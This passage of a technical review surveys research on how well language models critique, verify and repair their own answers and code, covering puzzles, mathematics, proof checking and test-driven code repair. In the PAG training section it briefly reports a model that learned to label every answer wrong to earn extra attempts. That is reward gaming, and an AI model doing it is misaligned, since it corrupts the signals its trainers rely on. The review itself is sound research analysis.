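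With up to ten rounds of self-critique, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 85.5% on 600 Blocksworld problems, and to 89.3% when it judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict. With a sound verifier in the same loop, it reached 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 89.5%, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemini also improved from 60.7% to 93.2% on a package-delivery puzzle. These models date from 2024, but they did far better than GPT-4 had in the earlier papers.

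Most of the gain depended on the instructions for checking. On a harder set of Blocksworld problems, the complete prompt raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of it one after another:

| Critique prompt | Accuracy after up to ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of the puzzle | 74.4% |
| Also without the three steps for checking an action | 64.0% |
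| Also without the request to verify each action | 57.5% |

The last prompt still asked the model to reason step by step about the plan, but the gain had almost disappeared. Better task instructions don't explain the gain from self-critique here, as they did in Huang and colleagues' word-list example, because the prompt for writing the plan already contained the rules. The gain also depends on the model, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

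A test by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) suggests that recent models need less guidance, at least on puzzles of this type. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, they asked five models to reconsider their answers once. One task was SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Like graph colouring, it is hard to solve but easy to check. The others included multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each cell below gives the share of all questions where the answer changed from wrong to right, then the share where it changed from right to wrong.

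| Fixed / spoiled | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% / 2.1% | 8.5% / 9.8% | 9.0% / 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% / 0% | 12.8% / 13.3% | 11.0% / 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% / 0.4% | 7.0% / 3.3% | 15.0% / 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% / 0.4% | 15.5% / 9.8% | 15.5% / 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0% / 0% | 4.0% / 2.9% | 10.6% / 9.3% |

On SAT, the models removed about two-thirds of their errors on average and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4's habit of rejecting nearly every right colouring therefore looks like a weakness of models from that period rather than of language models in general. On the other two tests, the models fixed a similar share of questions in many cases, but they also changed many right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this to more than a third of its right answers on BBEH.

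Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT and BBEH, 2.5 for the exam) gained the least overall. It had less room to improve because it started at 97% on SAT and 84% on BBEH. Stav and colleagues also suggest that a strong model may already correct errors while reasoning towards its first answer, leaving fewer to find in a separate review.

### Training a model to correct itself

Training, like prompting, can improve self-critique. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three small models on mathematics, rewarding them for correct answers and for correct verdicts on their own answers. The models rewrote an answer only after judging it wrong. Training required an answer key, but the trained models worked without one.

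Before training, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model recognised 14% of its wrong answers on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After training, it recognised 76% of them and accepted 94% of its right answers. Yet revising its answers raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.3%. The average gain across four mathematics tests was also two points. A model trained with SCoRe, an earlier method that the researchers reimplemented for comparison, gained 2.6 points from revision but started lower and finished about a point behind.

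The verdicts explain part of this small gain. The model correctly flagged about 15 of every 100 answers as wrong, but revision increased the number of right answers by only two. Tyen and colleagues had found that models could fix errors if someone located them. Here the model had learned to tell when an answer was wrong, and fixing the answer had become harder than judging it.

Two failed versions of the training show how easily self-correction goes wrong. When the model always had to give a second answer, it learned to repeat the first. When the reward for a later answer also counted towards the model's verdict on its previous answer, it learned to call every answer wrong, because that gave it another attempt.

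### The comparison at equal cost

No study reporting large gains on puzzles since 2025 properly controls for compute. Stav and colleagues compare two model calls with one. Bohnet and colleagues' method used about six calls per problem, or 14 with voting, while the baseline used one. Majority voting had barely helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld, so extra attempts alone probably wouldn't explain a gain of 36 points, but neither study tests this.

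Comparing methods that use the same number of responses has changed conclusions before. Huang and colleagues tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With six responses, debate raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.2%, but a majority vote over six independent responses reached 85.3%. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%.

Training appears to have reversed that result for one small model. Jiang and colleagues compared a set of answers, each followed by one round of self-correction, with twice as many independent answers, using a majority vote in both cases. On MATH500, their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with self-correction than with independent sampling, even when independent sampling was allowed four times as many solutions in total. This is the clearest result in favor of self-critique at equal compute,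 though the comparison measures compute by the number of solutions rather than the exact amount of text, and it covers only mathematics.

Evidence conflicts on whether reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, do better with independent attempts or with attempts that build on earlier ones. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that independent attempts did better on mathematics and coding with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mainly because a model that builds on earlier attempts explores fewer different solutions. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the reverse at matched compute for GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. Its method combines successive refinements with a vote that gives more weight to answers the model is less uncertain about, so the results may differ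 partly because the two studies used different methods to choose the final answer.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested whether small models could find the flaws in their earlier reasoning when given the correct answer. Longer reasoning during this review was associated with lower accuracy in both ordinary and reasoning models. This is a reason not to judge a self-review by its length, although a hard problem can cause both a long review and a wrong answer.

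Majority voting is also a less convenient alternative to self-critique in programming, because correct programs rarely have the same text, whereas correct answers to a mathematics problem are the same number. Grouping programs by what they do requires running them, which is outside feedback rather than self-critique.

### From puzzles to software

Formal puzzles suit these experiments because a sound verifier can score every verdict and researchers can generate new instances that no model has seen. The puzzles test whether a model can apply stated rules to its own work. GPT-4's invented links showed that a language model can fail at a check that is trivial for a short program, and the SAT results show that later models can do much better on such checks.

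The best of these checks depend on features that software lacks. Blocksworld has four actions, and the prompt can state exactly when each is allowed and what it changes. But a line of code may call a function whose behaviour depends on other files, and a model that only rereads its change has to rely on its assumptions about that function. A plan also starts from one known arrangement of blocks, while a program has to work on every permitted input. Going through a plan action by action is like tracing a program by hand on one input, and running the program does that faster and without mistakes.

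Some parts of a programming request, such as a required function name or output format, resemble a puzzle's rules, and self-critique is probably most useful for these. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how checkable each type of BBEH task was. The more checkable tasks tended to gain more from self-correction (a rank correlation of 0.65). The researchers did not test code, and they warn that their results may not carry over to it.

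Researchers have mostly stopped building systems that rely on unaided self-critique. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that almost every new system for refining outputs bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running code.

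## Measurements of how accurately models judge solutions

In most self-critique experiments, a model judges an answer and then rewrites it, so a poor final score can come from either step. Other researchers measure judging alone by asking a model to judge a finished answer and comparing its verdict with the known truth. In most of these tests, models accept right answers more often than wrong ones, which is enough for filtering to help. But models are worst at catching the errors of strong generators, and an agent built on a strong model has to catch those errors in its own work.

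### Balanced accuracy

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading when most answers are right or most are wrong. If 90 of 100 programs work, a verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A verifier that approves everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A verifier that rejects everything also scores 50%, and a coin toss scores 50% on average.

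Balanced accuracy is (A + 1 − F)/2, where A is the true acceptance rate and F is the false acceptance rate. It exceeds 50% exactly when filtering helps (A > F), but it does not determine how much filtering helps. For example, a verifier with A = 0.99 and F = 0.49 and one with A = 0.51 and F = 0.01 both score 75%. The first only roughly doubles the odds that an accepted answer is right, while the second multiplies them by 51 but rejects about half of the right answers. The second is better for an agent that can easily try again, though the first may be better for an agent that rewrites whatever it rejects.

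### Difficulty, generator and verifier

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language-reasoning questions from 12 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks involves code. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model then judged answers from all 15, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A problem counted as easy if most of the models' answers were right.

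Verifiers accepted more of the right answers on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. This is probably because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems their own answer is often wrong, so they reject a right answer for not matching it. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a solving mistake in 39.1% of cases. Checking this way is partly a second attempt at solving, so it lacks the advantage over solving that checking has in complexity theory. On hard language-reasoning questions with only a few options, balanced accuracy fell below 50%. This can happen when a verifier keeps choosing a wrong option, because it then rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own.

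The generator's strength mattered most for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The share of correct answers accepted was mostly above 70% and rose only slightly with the generator's strength. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

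Faulty answer keys might exaggerate this drop in rejections, because a strong model makes so few real mistakes that mislabelled answers form a larger share of its "wrong" ones. But the drop appeared for nearly all verifiers, including two reasoning models, in all three fields.

The benefit of a verifier's own solving ability depended on problem difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving also judged solutions more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9. On harder problems the benefit levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged answers with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B and the small Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about ten points, which suggests that a model can know the right answer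 and still miss a subtle error in another solution.

These patterns determine where filtering helps. On fairly easy mathematics problems, using GPT-4o as a filter narrowed the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Strong generators gained much less from filtering, and replacing a 7B-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference for them.

### Larger models as judges

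Song and colleagues measured the generation–verification gap itself, using models that had gone through pre-training (the main phase of learning from text) but had not been trained as assistants. For each school mathematics problem in GSM8K, a generator wrote 128 answers. A verifier reasoned about each answer and scored it from 1 to 10, and the researchers filtered the answers by score. The table gives the gain in accuracy from filtering, in percentage points, for four sizes of Qwen-2.

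| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The gain rises with the verifier's size in every row. With the 72B verifier, the gain falls from 21.6 points for the weakest generator to 2.3 for the strongest. Part of this drop occurs because a generator that is usually right has less room to improve. But the rejection rates that Zhou and colleagues measured also fall as the generator gets stronger, and those rates do not depend on the number of errors.

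When models check their own solutions, shown on the table's diagonal, the gain has no clear trend above the smallest size. The relative gap, which allows for the room left to improve, grew steadily with pre-training compute under some checking methods, such as scoring after written reasoning. Some medium-sized models gained nothing when the score was only the probability they gave to the word "Correct". The smallest models gained almost nothing or lost accuracy under nearly every method.

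This growth was limited on two other tasks. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models of all four sizes gained less than one point from checking their own answers, although the largest answered 41% correctly. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, only the 72B model improved, gaining 17 points from a starting accuracy of 8.8%. The smaller models failed to benefit even though a filled-in sudoku is easy to check, which supports Stechly and colleagues' objection to the complexity argument.

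For factual knowledge, the gap may open and then close during training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise true statements before they could produce them, and in most cases their ability to produce them later caught up. This need not conflict with the trivia result, where a model had to sort its own answers and may have known most facts either well or not at all.

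When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as true. The researchers did not test code, but if the same happens with a library function whose arguments have changed, a model might write the new form correctly and still approve code that uses the old one.

### Judging the steps of olympiad proofs

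*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions, most of them proofs, that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad problems. Human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error. They marked 58% of the steps as right.

Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps it judged correctly (the "verification rate") was higher than the share it had written correctly (the "solve rate"). Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating it.

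However, the verification rate and the solve rate are not comparable. A judge that calls every step correct, without reading the solution, agrees with the experts only on the steps that are right, so its verification rate always equals the solve rate. Equal rates therefore do not indicate equal skill. When most steps are wrong, a judge that rejects every step has a verification rate above the solve rate. In general, the verification rate is higher whenever the judge rejects more wrong steps than right ones.

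GPT-4.1 judged all 1,860 steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. About 63% of its verdicts were still correct, five points more than if it had accepted every step. The comparison in *Hard2Verify* is evidence that models' verdicts on their own proofs contain useful information, but it is not evidence that judging is easier for them than solving.

The acceptance rates are more informative. These cover steps from all three generators:

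| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 21.4% | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 38.3% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 56.2% |

The weaker judges approved nearly everything. GPT-5 did much better, especially on whole solutions, which count as wrong if any step is wrong. Its rates on whole solutions correspond to accepting 36 of the 42 right ones and 10 of the 158 wrong ones. Keeping only the solutions it accepted would raise the share of right ones from 21% to 78%. So a judge can be very useful on hard problems even if, like GPT-5, it misses a fifth of the wrong steps.

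Longer reasoning also improved the verdicts of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models. Taking a majority vote over several quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B did not.

### Their own work and other models' work

An agent can ask its own model or a different one to review its work. Lu and colleagues compared the two approaches with 37 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves and closely related models more often, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

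This seems to contradict the finding by Song and colleagues that self-checking improves with scale. Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier study used older models, and that in their own data, older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also gained from self-checking. The newer reasoning models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of answers from the two older families. This fits the reason Stav and colleagues suggested for Gemini Pro's small gains from self-correction.

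Models also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar in content to their own. But this comparison does not hold the generator fixed. For one of the best models, "other families" include many weaker generators, whose errors are easier to catch. The averages therefore probably overstate the advantage of using a verifier from a different family.

*Hard2Verify* allows a small test of whether models favour their own solutions, with the generator held fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught fewer errors in Gemini's solutions than in those of the other two models, so bias towards itself can't be the only reason Gemini missed its own errors. Gemini also accepted more of its own correct steps (92.9%) than of GPT-5's (85.1%), perhaps because its own style of argument was easier for it to process.

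Iyengar found that almost every model fails to detect certain errors, so a second model's approval is not independent evidence. A second check is still useful because it may catch errors that the first model misses.

### Judging code by reading it

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models judge their own programs without running them. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote ten solutions per problem for LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. The models then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each program was correct, and the benchmarks' tests determined the right answer. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's pass rates, shares of "Yes" answers and balanced accuracies.

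| Model and benchmark | Programs correct | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 55% | 80% | 31% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 40% | 82% | 65% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 80% | 50% | 24% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BigCodeBench | 46% | 55% | 32% | 59% |

Filtering helps in all four cases, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-Coder judged contest programs fairly well and library code poorly, possibly because it had to guess what the library functions do. But gpt-oss-20b was about equally bad at both, with balanced accuracies of 63% and 62%.

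On LiveCodeBench, about 80% of gpt-oss-20b's programs were correct, but only 55% of its verdicts on whether programs were correct were right. The verdicts were still good enough for filtering programs, but using them to decide which programs to revise would be risky. Nearly three-quarters of the programs it rejected were correct, so rewriting them would increase the number of correct programs only if a rewrite were at least 2.7 times as likely to fix a wrong program as to break a correct one.

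These figures probably understate what the models can do. gpt-oss-20b normally reasons before answering, but the researchers made it skip this step, and they say this lowered its accuracy. In *Hard2Verify*, where it reasoned at length, the same model judged whole mathematical solutions with a balanced accuracy of 84%.

Campos and colleagues also tried to predict correctness from the models' confidence and internal activations. Much of the predictors' apparent success came from recognising problems that the model tends to fail. When applied to a programming language other than the one they were fitted on, the predictors ranked a correct program above an incorrect one for the same problem only 58–64% of the time. A judge can therefore score well across many tasks but give an agent little help in choosing between two attempts at the same task.

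*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on pairs of correct and buggy programs from three sets of short problems. In most cases, the models wrongly rejected correct programs far more often than they wrongly accepted buggy ones. When asked only for a yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs and 59% of the correct MBPP programs, while accepting 2% and 7% of the buggy ones. In almost half of their explanations for wrong rejections, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that the task did not contain.

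The wording of the prompt changed the results. GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct MBPP programs when asked only for a verdict, but 88% when also asked to explain and fix any fault. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so this result does not show that reasoning harms judgment. The request for a fix seems to have made the model more likely to report faults, much as Huang and colleagues' instruction to "find problems" had done. A coding agent's review prompt should therefore ask whether the program is correct before mentioning repairs, or leave repairs to a separate step.

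The low false acceptance rates in this study may understate how often judges accept wrong programs, because the buggy programs were mostly correct solutions with a planted fault. Such faults may be easier to spot than the mistakes a strong model makes when trying to write a correct program. With Qwen3-Coder's own BigCodeBench programs, false acceptances were the bigger problem. GPT-4.1-mini also leaned towards acceptance in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), with false positives at 23% and false negatives at 16%. No model in that paper showed more than moderate agreement with the tests.

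Choosing the better of two programs is also difficult, even though it doesn't require setting a threshold. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) contains 5,352 pairs of good and bad responses to tasks in code writing, code repair and unit test writing. The judges in its comparison were much less accurate on its code-writing pairs than on those in earlier benchmarks.

The evidence on code, like the evidence on mathematics, shows that models' verdicts are informative but unreliable. Whether models more often accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones varies with the model, the task and the prompt. Neither Campos and colleagues nor Jin and Chen had one verifier judge programs from generators of different strengths, so they could not test whether stronger generators also make bugs that are harder to detect.

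## Experiments on repairing short programs with test results

A model that judges code by reading it has to guess how the program behaves. Running the program on tests gives it evidence instead. On short, self-contained problems, correct tests raise scores considerably, but much of the gain comes from knowing which program to keep. A model that repairs its programs using tests it wrote itself can end up with fewer correct programs than it started with.

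### The repair loop

The model first writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on a set of tests. If a test fails, the model gets back its program with either an error message or the input and the expected and actual outputs. It then writes a new version, and the cycle repeats until every test passes or the rounds run out. In some experiments, the model also explains the failure before rewriting the program.

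Two methods from early 2023, Self-Debug and Reflexion, made this loop popular. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to three kinds of task with different access to tests. When translating C++ functions into Python, the model was given all ten tests for each function. On MBPP, it was given one of three tests, and the other two stayed hidden for scoring. For database queries, it had no tests, only the table its query returned.

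With test results and its own explanation of the code, GPT-4 raised its share of correct code translations from 77.3% to 90.4%. Without running the code, its score never exceeded 78.4%. On MBPP, the one visible test raised its score from 72.8% to 80.6%, but on database queries it gained at most 0.4 points. When Codex, an older OpenAI model for code, was told only that its translation was wrong, its score rose from 80.4% to 89.3%, about three-quarters of the gain it made with full feedback. GPT-4 made only about a quarter of its full-feedback gain when told only that its translation was wrong.

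In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the model write its own unit tests for programming tasks. After a failure, the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong and kept it for the next attempt. Reflexion scored 91% on HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues objected that Self-Debug's scores could not count as single-attempt results because it relied on ground-truth tests.

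The same objection applies to Reflexion. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out that Reflexion checked each program against the hidden tests before repairing it. This check keeps correct programs out of the repair loop, as did the oracle labels that Huang and colleagues criticised.

### Repair compared with fresh attempts

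In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with drawing the same number of fresh programs to see whether repair is worth the compute. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama 13B on HumanEval and on APPS, a collection of harder problems that includes programming-contest tasks. Both methods could use the complete tests, which would reveal any correct program that either method produced.

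Repair won some of these comparisons and lost others. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten first drafts with one repair each solved 5% more problems than 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer than 22 fresh programs. The best results were 8% above fresh sampling for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% above it for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained little overall, though on contest-level problems it did up to 34% better. (These percentages are relative to the pass rate of fresh sampling, so a large one can mean few extra problems where that rate is low.)

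Olausson and colleagues found that repair and fresh sampling tend to succeed on the same problems, so it is hard to predict which will do better. Using more of the budget for first drafts helped more consistently than using it for repairs, probably because a larger set of drafts is more likely to contain one that is nearly right.

They also tested whether poor explanations of the failures were limiting repair. Sixteen people wrote explanations for 40 failing GPT-4 programs, two for each program, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations to 52.6% with the human ones. On contest problems, it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones. People sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

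GPT-4 could often carry out a repair that it couldn't work out itself, much as PaLM 2 could fix a puzzle solution once someone had located its first mistake. GPT-4's difficulty finding faults in its own programs was observed in 2023, and newer models are probably better at it.

### Oracle tests and self-generated tests

Olausson and colleagues gave the model reliable tests, so Chen, Tao and colleagues measured what happens without them. Four models attempted problems from HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests, and repaired their programs for two rounds. One condition used oracle tests. In the others, each model wrote ten tests per problem and repaired any program that failed one of them.

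| Correct on HumanEval+ | First program | Oracle tests, with details | Own tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 79.3% |

Every model improved when it repaired programs using oracle tests and got worse when it used tests it had written itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 5.5 points with the oracle tests and lost 9.7 with its own.

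Of the expected outputs in Claude's tests, 89% were right. But a single wrong one in a suite of ten tests is enough to reject a correct program. If the errors had been spread randomly across the tests, about 32% of the suites would have had none. In fact, 57% had none, because the errors were concentrated in certain problems.

That still leaves 43% of the suites with a mistake. Only 11% of Claude's first programs were wrong, so for at least 32% of the problems, a correct program must have been tested against a faulty suite. False rejections therefore outnumbered justified ones by at least roughly three to one. In the terms of the revision formula, Claude's tests had a true acceptance rate of at most about 64%. Because its starting accuracy was so high, repair had to fix wrong programs at eight times the rate at which it broke correct ones to keep the score from falling. Claude must have left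 most of the wrongly rejected programs working, or its score would have fallen much further.

Seeing the details of a failed test helped Claude when the tests were oracle tests: it reached 94.5% with the details and 92.7% with only the verdict. When Claude used its own tests, the details did more harm than the verdict alone. This makes sense because a model that follows a wrong expected output can break a correct program. In one example, GPT-4o had correctly written a function that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. Its own test expected 1 instead of the correct answer, 4, and GPT-4o changed its reading of the task to match the test.

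Writing more tests did not help. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of ten, the share of test suites without an error fell from 59% to 48%, and its score after one round of detailed feedback dropped from 84.1% to 83.5%. When a program fails a test that the agent wrote, the agent should therefore check the test's expected output against the request before changing the program.

### Harder problems and program states

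Self-written tests helped more on problems that the model often got wrong. On 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's first programs were correct 46.0% of the time. Two rounds of repair using only the pass-or-fail results of its own tests raised this to 49.1%, and detailed feedback raised it to 48.0%. Most of the gain came from medium-difficulty problems, while detailed feedback lowered the score on easy ones.

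The starting accuracy explains the difference. Most of the programs that failed a self-written test were correct on HumanEval+ but wrong on LiveCodeBench, so on LiveCodeBench repair had more wrong programs to fix and fewer correct ones to break. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the paper's figure and argument support the version given here.) The other three models still did not improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 55.8% and ended at the same score with verdicts, but fell to 49.3% with details.

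Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried feedback that doesn't depend on the expected outputs. They split each program into short blocks, ran it on the model's test inputs and recorded the values of the variables before and after each block. They gave the model these states without an expected output or a verdict, and it had to judge whether the program was behaving as the task required. In the list example, GPT-4o checked the states, concluded that they were right and kept its program, which was correct.

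| Correct after two rounds with program states | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% (+0.6) | 79.1% (+2.6) | 47.6% (+1.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% (−1.8) | 76.2% (−0.8) | 56.4% (+0.6) |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.4% (+0.6) | 69.6% (−1.6) | 30.7% (+0.5) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.3% (+0.6) | 72.0% (+1.4) | 36.4% (+0.6) |

Program states avoided most of the harm, but the gains are small. On HumanEval+, 0.6 points is a single problem. The paper's conclusion that this method consistently beats using test outcomes is too strong, since GPT-4o did better on LiveCodeBench with the plain verdicts of its own tests. The result suggests that self-written test inputs are safer to rely on than self-written answers. About 98% of Claude's inputs for HumanEval were valid, so an agent can learn a good deal by running its program on them and examining the output.

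### The control that changes the result

Most early studies of repair compared it with a single attempt, so they could not separate the value of the feedback from the value of trying again. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) therefore gave some models placebo feedback as a control.

The experiments tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the 378 tasks of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. After a failure, each model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. The first was blind resampling. In the second, a placebo, the model saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. The third, real feedback, added the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The fourth also asked the model to diagnose the failure in words.

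| Solved on MBPP+ | First attempt | Blind resampling | Empty notice | Test feedback | Feedback and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, test feedback scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than blind resampling. It also did no better than the empty notice, and in the larger models its small advantages over the notice were within the range of chance. At 7 billion parameters, the four conditions were statistically tied, but the written diagnosis used about two and a half times as many output tokens as blind resampling.

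Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model given its failed program tends to make small edits to it rather than look for another approach. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% under blind resampling. Longer prompts alone don't seem to be the cause, because adding the model's solutions to *other* tasks had no measurable effect. Of the three conditions that showed the failed program, the one with a written diagnosis produced the least repetition and was also the best or tied for best at every size.

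### Why anchoring costs stronger models less

The larger models copied their failed programs about as much as the smaller ones, but this hurt their results less. Verma argues that a stronger model's failed attempt is usually closer to a solution, so staying near it does less harm. Across six configurations, including two DeepSeek-Coder models, the penalty for seeing the failed program fell almost steadily as first-attempt accuracy rose, from 13.8 points in a model that started at 20% to 1.9 points in one that started at 71%.

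This trend arises partly because a model that fails less often has fewer tasks to retry, and so fewer points to lose. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks that the model failed at first gives a fairer comparison. The four configurations with the lowest starting scores lost 14–18% of their failed tasks to anchoring, with no clear trend among them. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 11% and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B lost 7%. The penalty per failure therefore also seems to shrink as starting scores rise, but only these last two models show it.

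### Do the facts in the feedback matter?

Verma found no benefit from the content of test feedback, but a second placebo study, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), did. İşcan fixed the hypotheses before generating any programs. To focus on persistent failures, the study used 290 pairings of a task and a small model (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. Every condition allowed four new attempts, and a successful program had to pass hidden tests as well as the public ones.

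| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Its failed program and a request for a different one | 8 |
| The same, with generic advice in place of facts | 11 |
| Facts about failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Its failed program and those facts | 26 |
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |

The facts were up to six of the tests that the program had failed, with inputs and expected outputs. The generic advice had the same layout and number of points, so the difference between 26 and 11 is good evidence that the model used the content of the facts. But the facts only offset the harm done by showing the failed program. The request for a different solution did not cause that harm, since the model still solved 23 cases when given the plain task with that request and no code. İşcan could not separate the effect of the code from the effect of making the prompt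 longer.

Blind resampling and code with facts each solved 26 cases, but only six cases were solved by both. Combining the two might therefore solve more than either alone, although two runs of blind resampling would also have solved different cases from each other. The advantage of real facts over generic advice is less certain than the main result suggests. It reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases, where one case was solved only with the facts and three only with the generic advice. That sample is too small to overturn the result from 290 cases, but it doesn't confirm it.

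The two studies may disagree because İşcan listed several failed tests and chose cases where repeating the same approach had already failed eight times. On an easier task, the fact that the last program was wrong may be the only feedback a small model can use.

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write short programs that make a simulated robot arm lift and stack cubes. After a failure, the model received a brief instruction for that type of failure, such as to grasp the object before lifting it, and wrote a new program without seeing the old one. Within five retries, it recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% for blind resampling.

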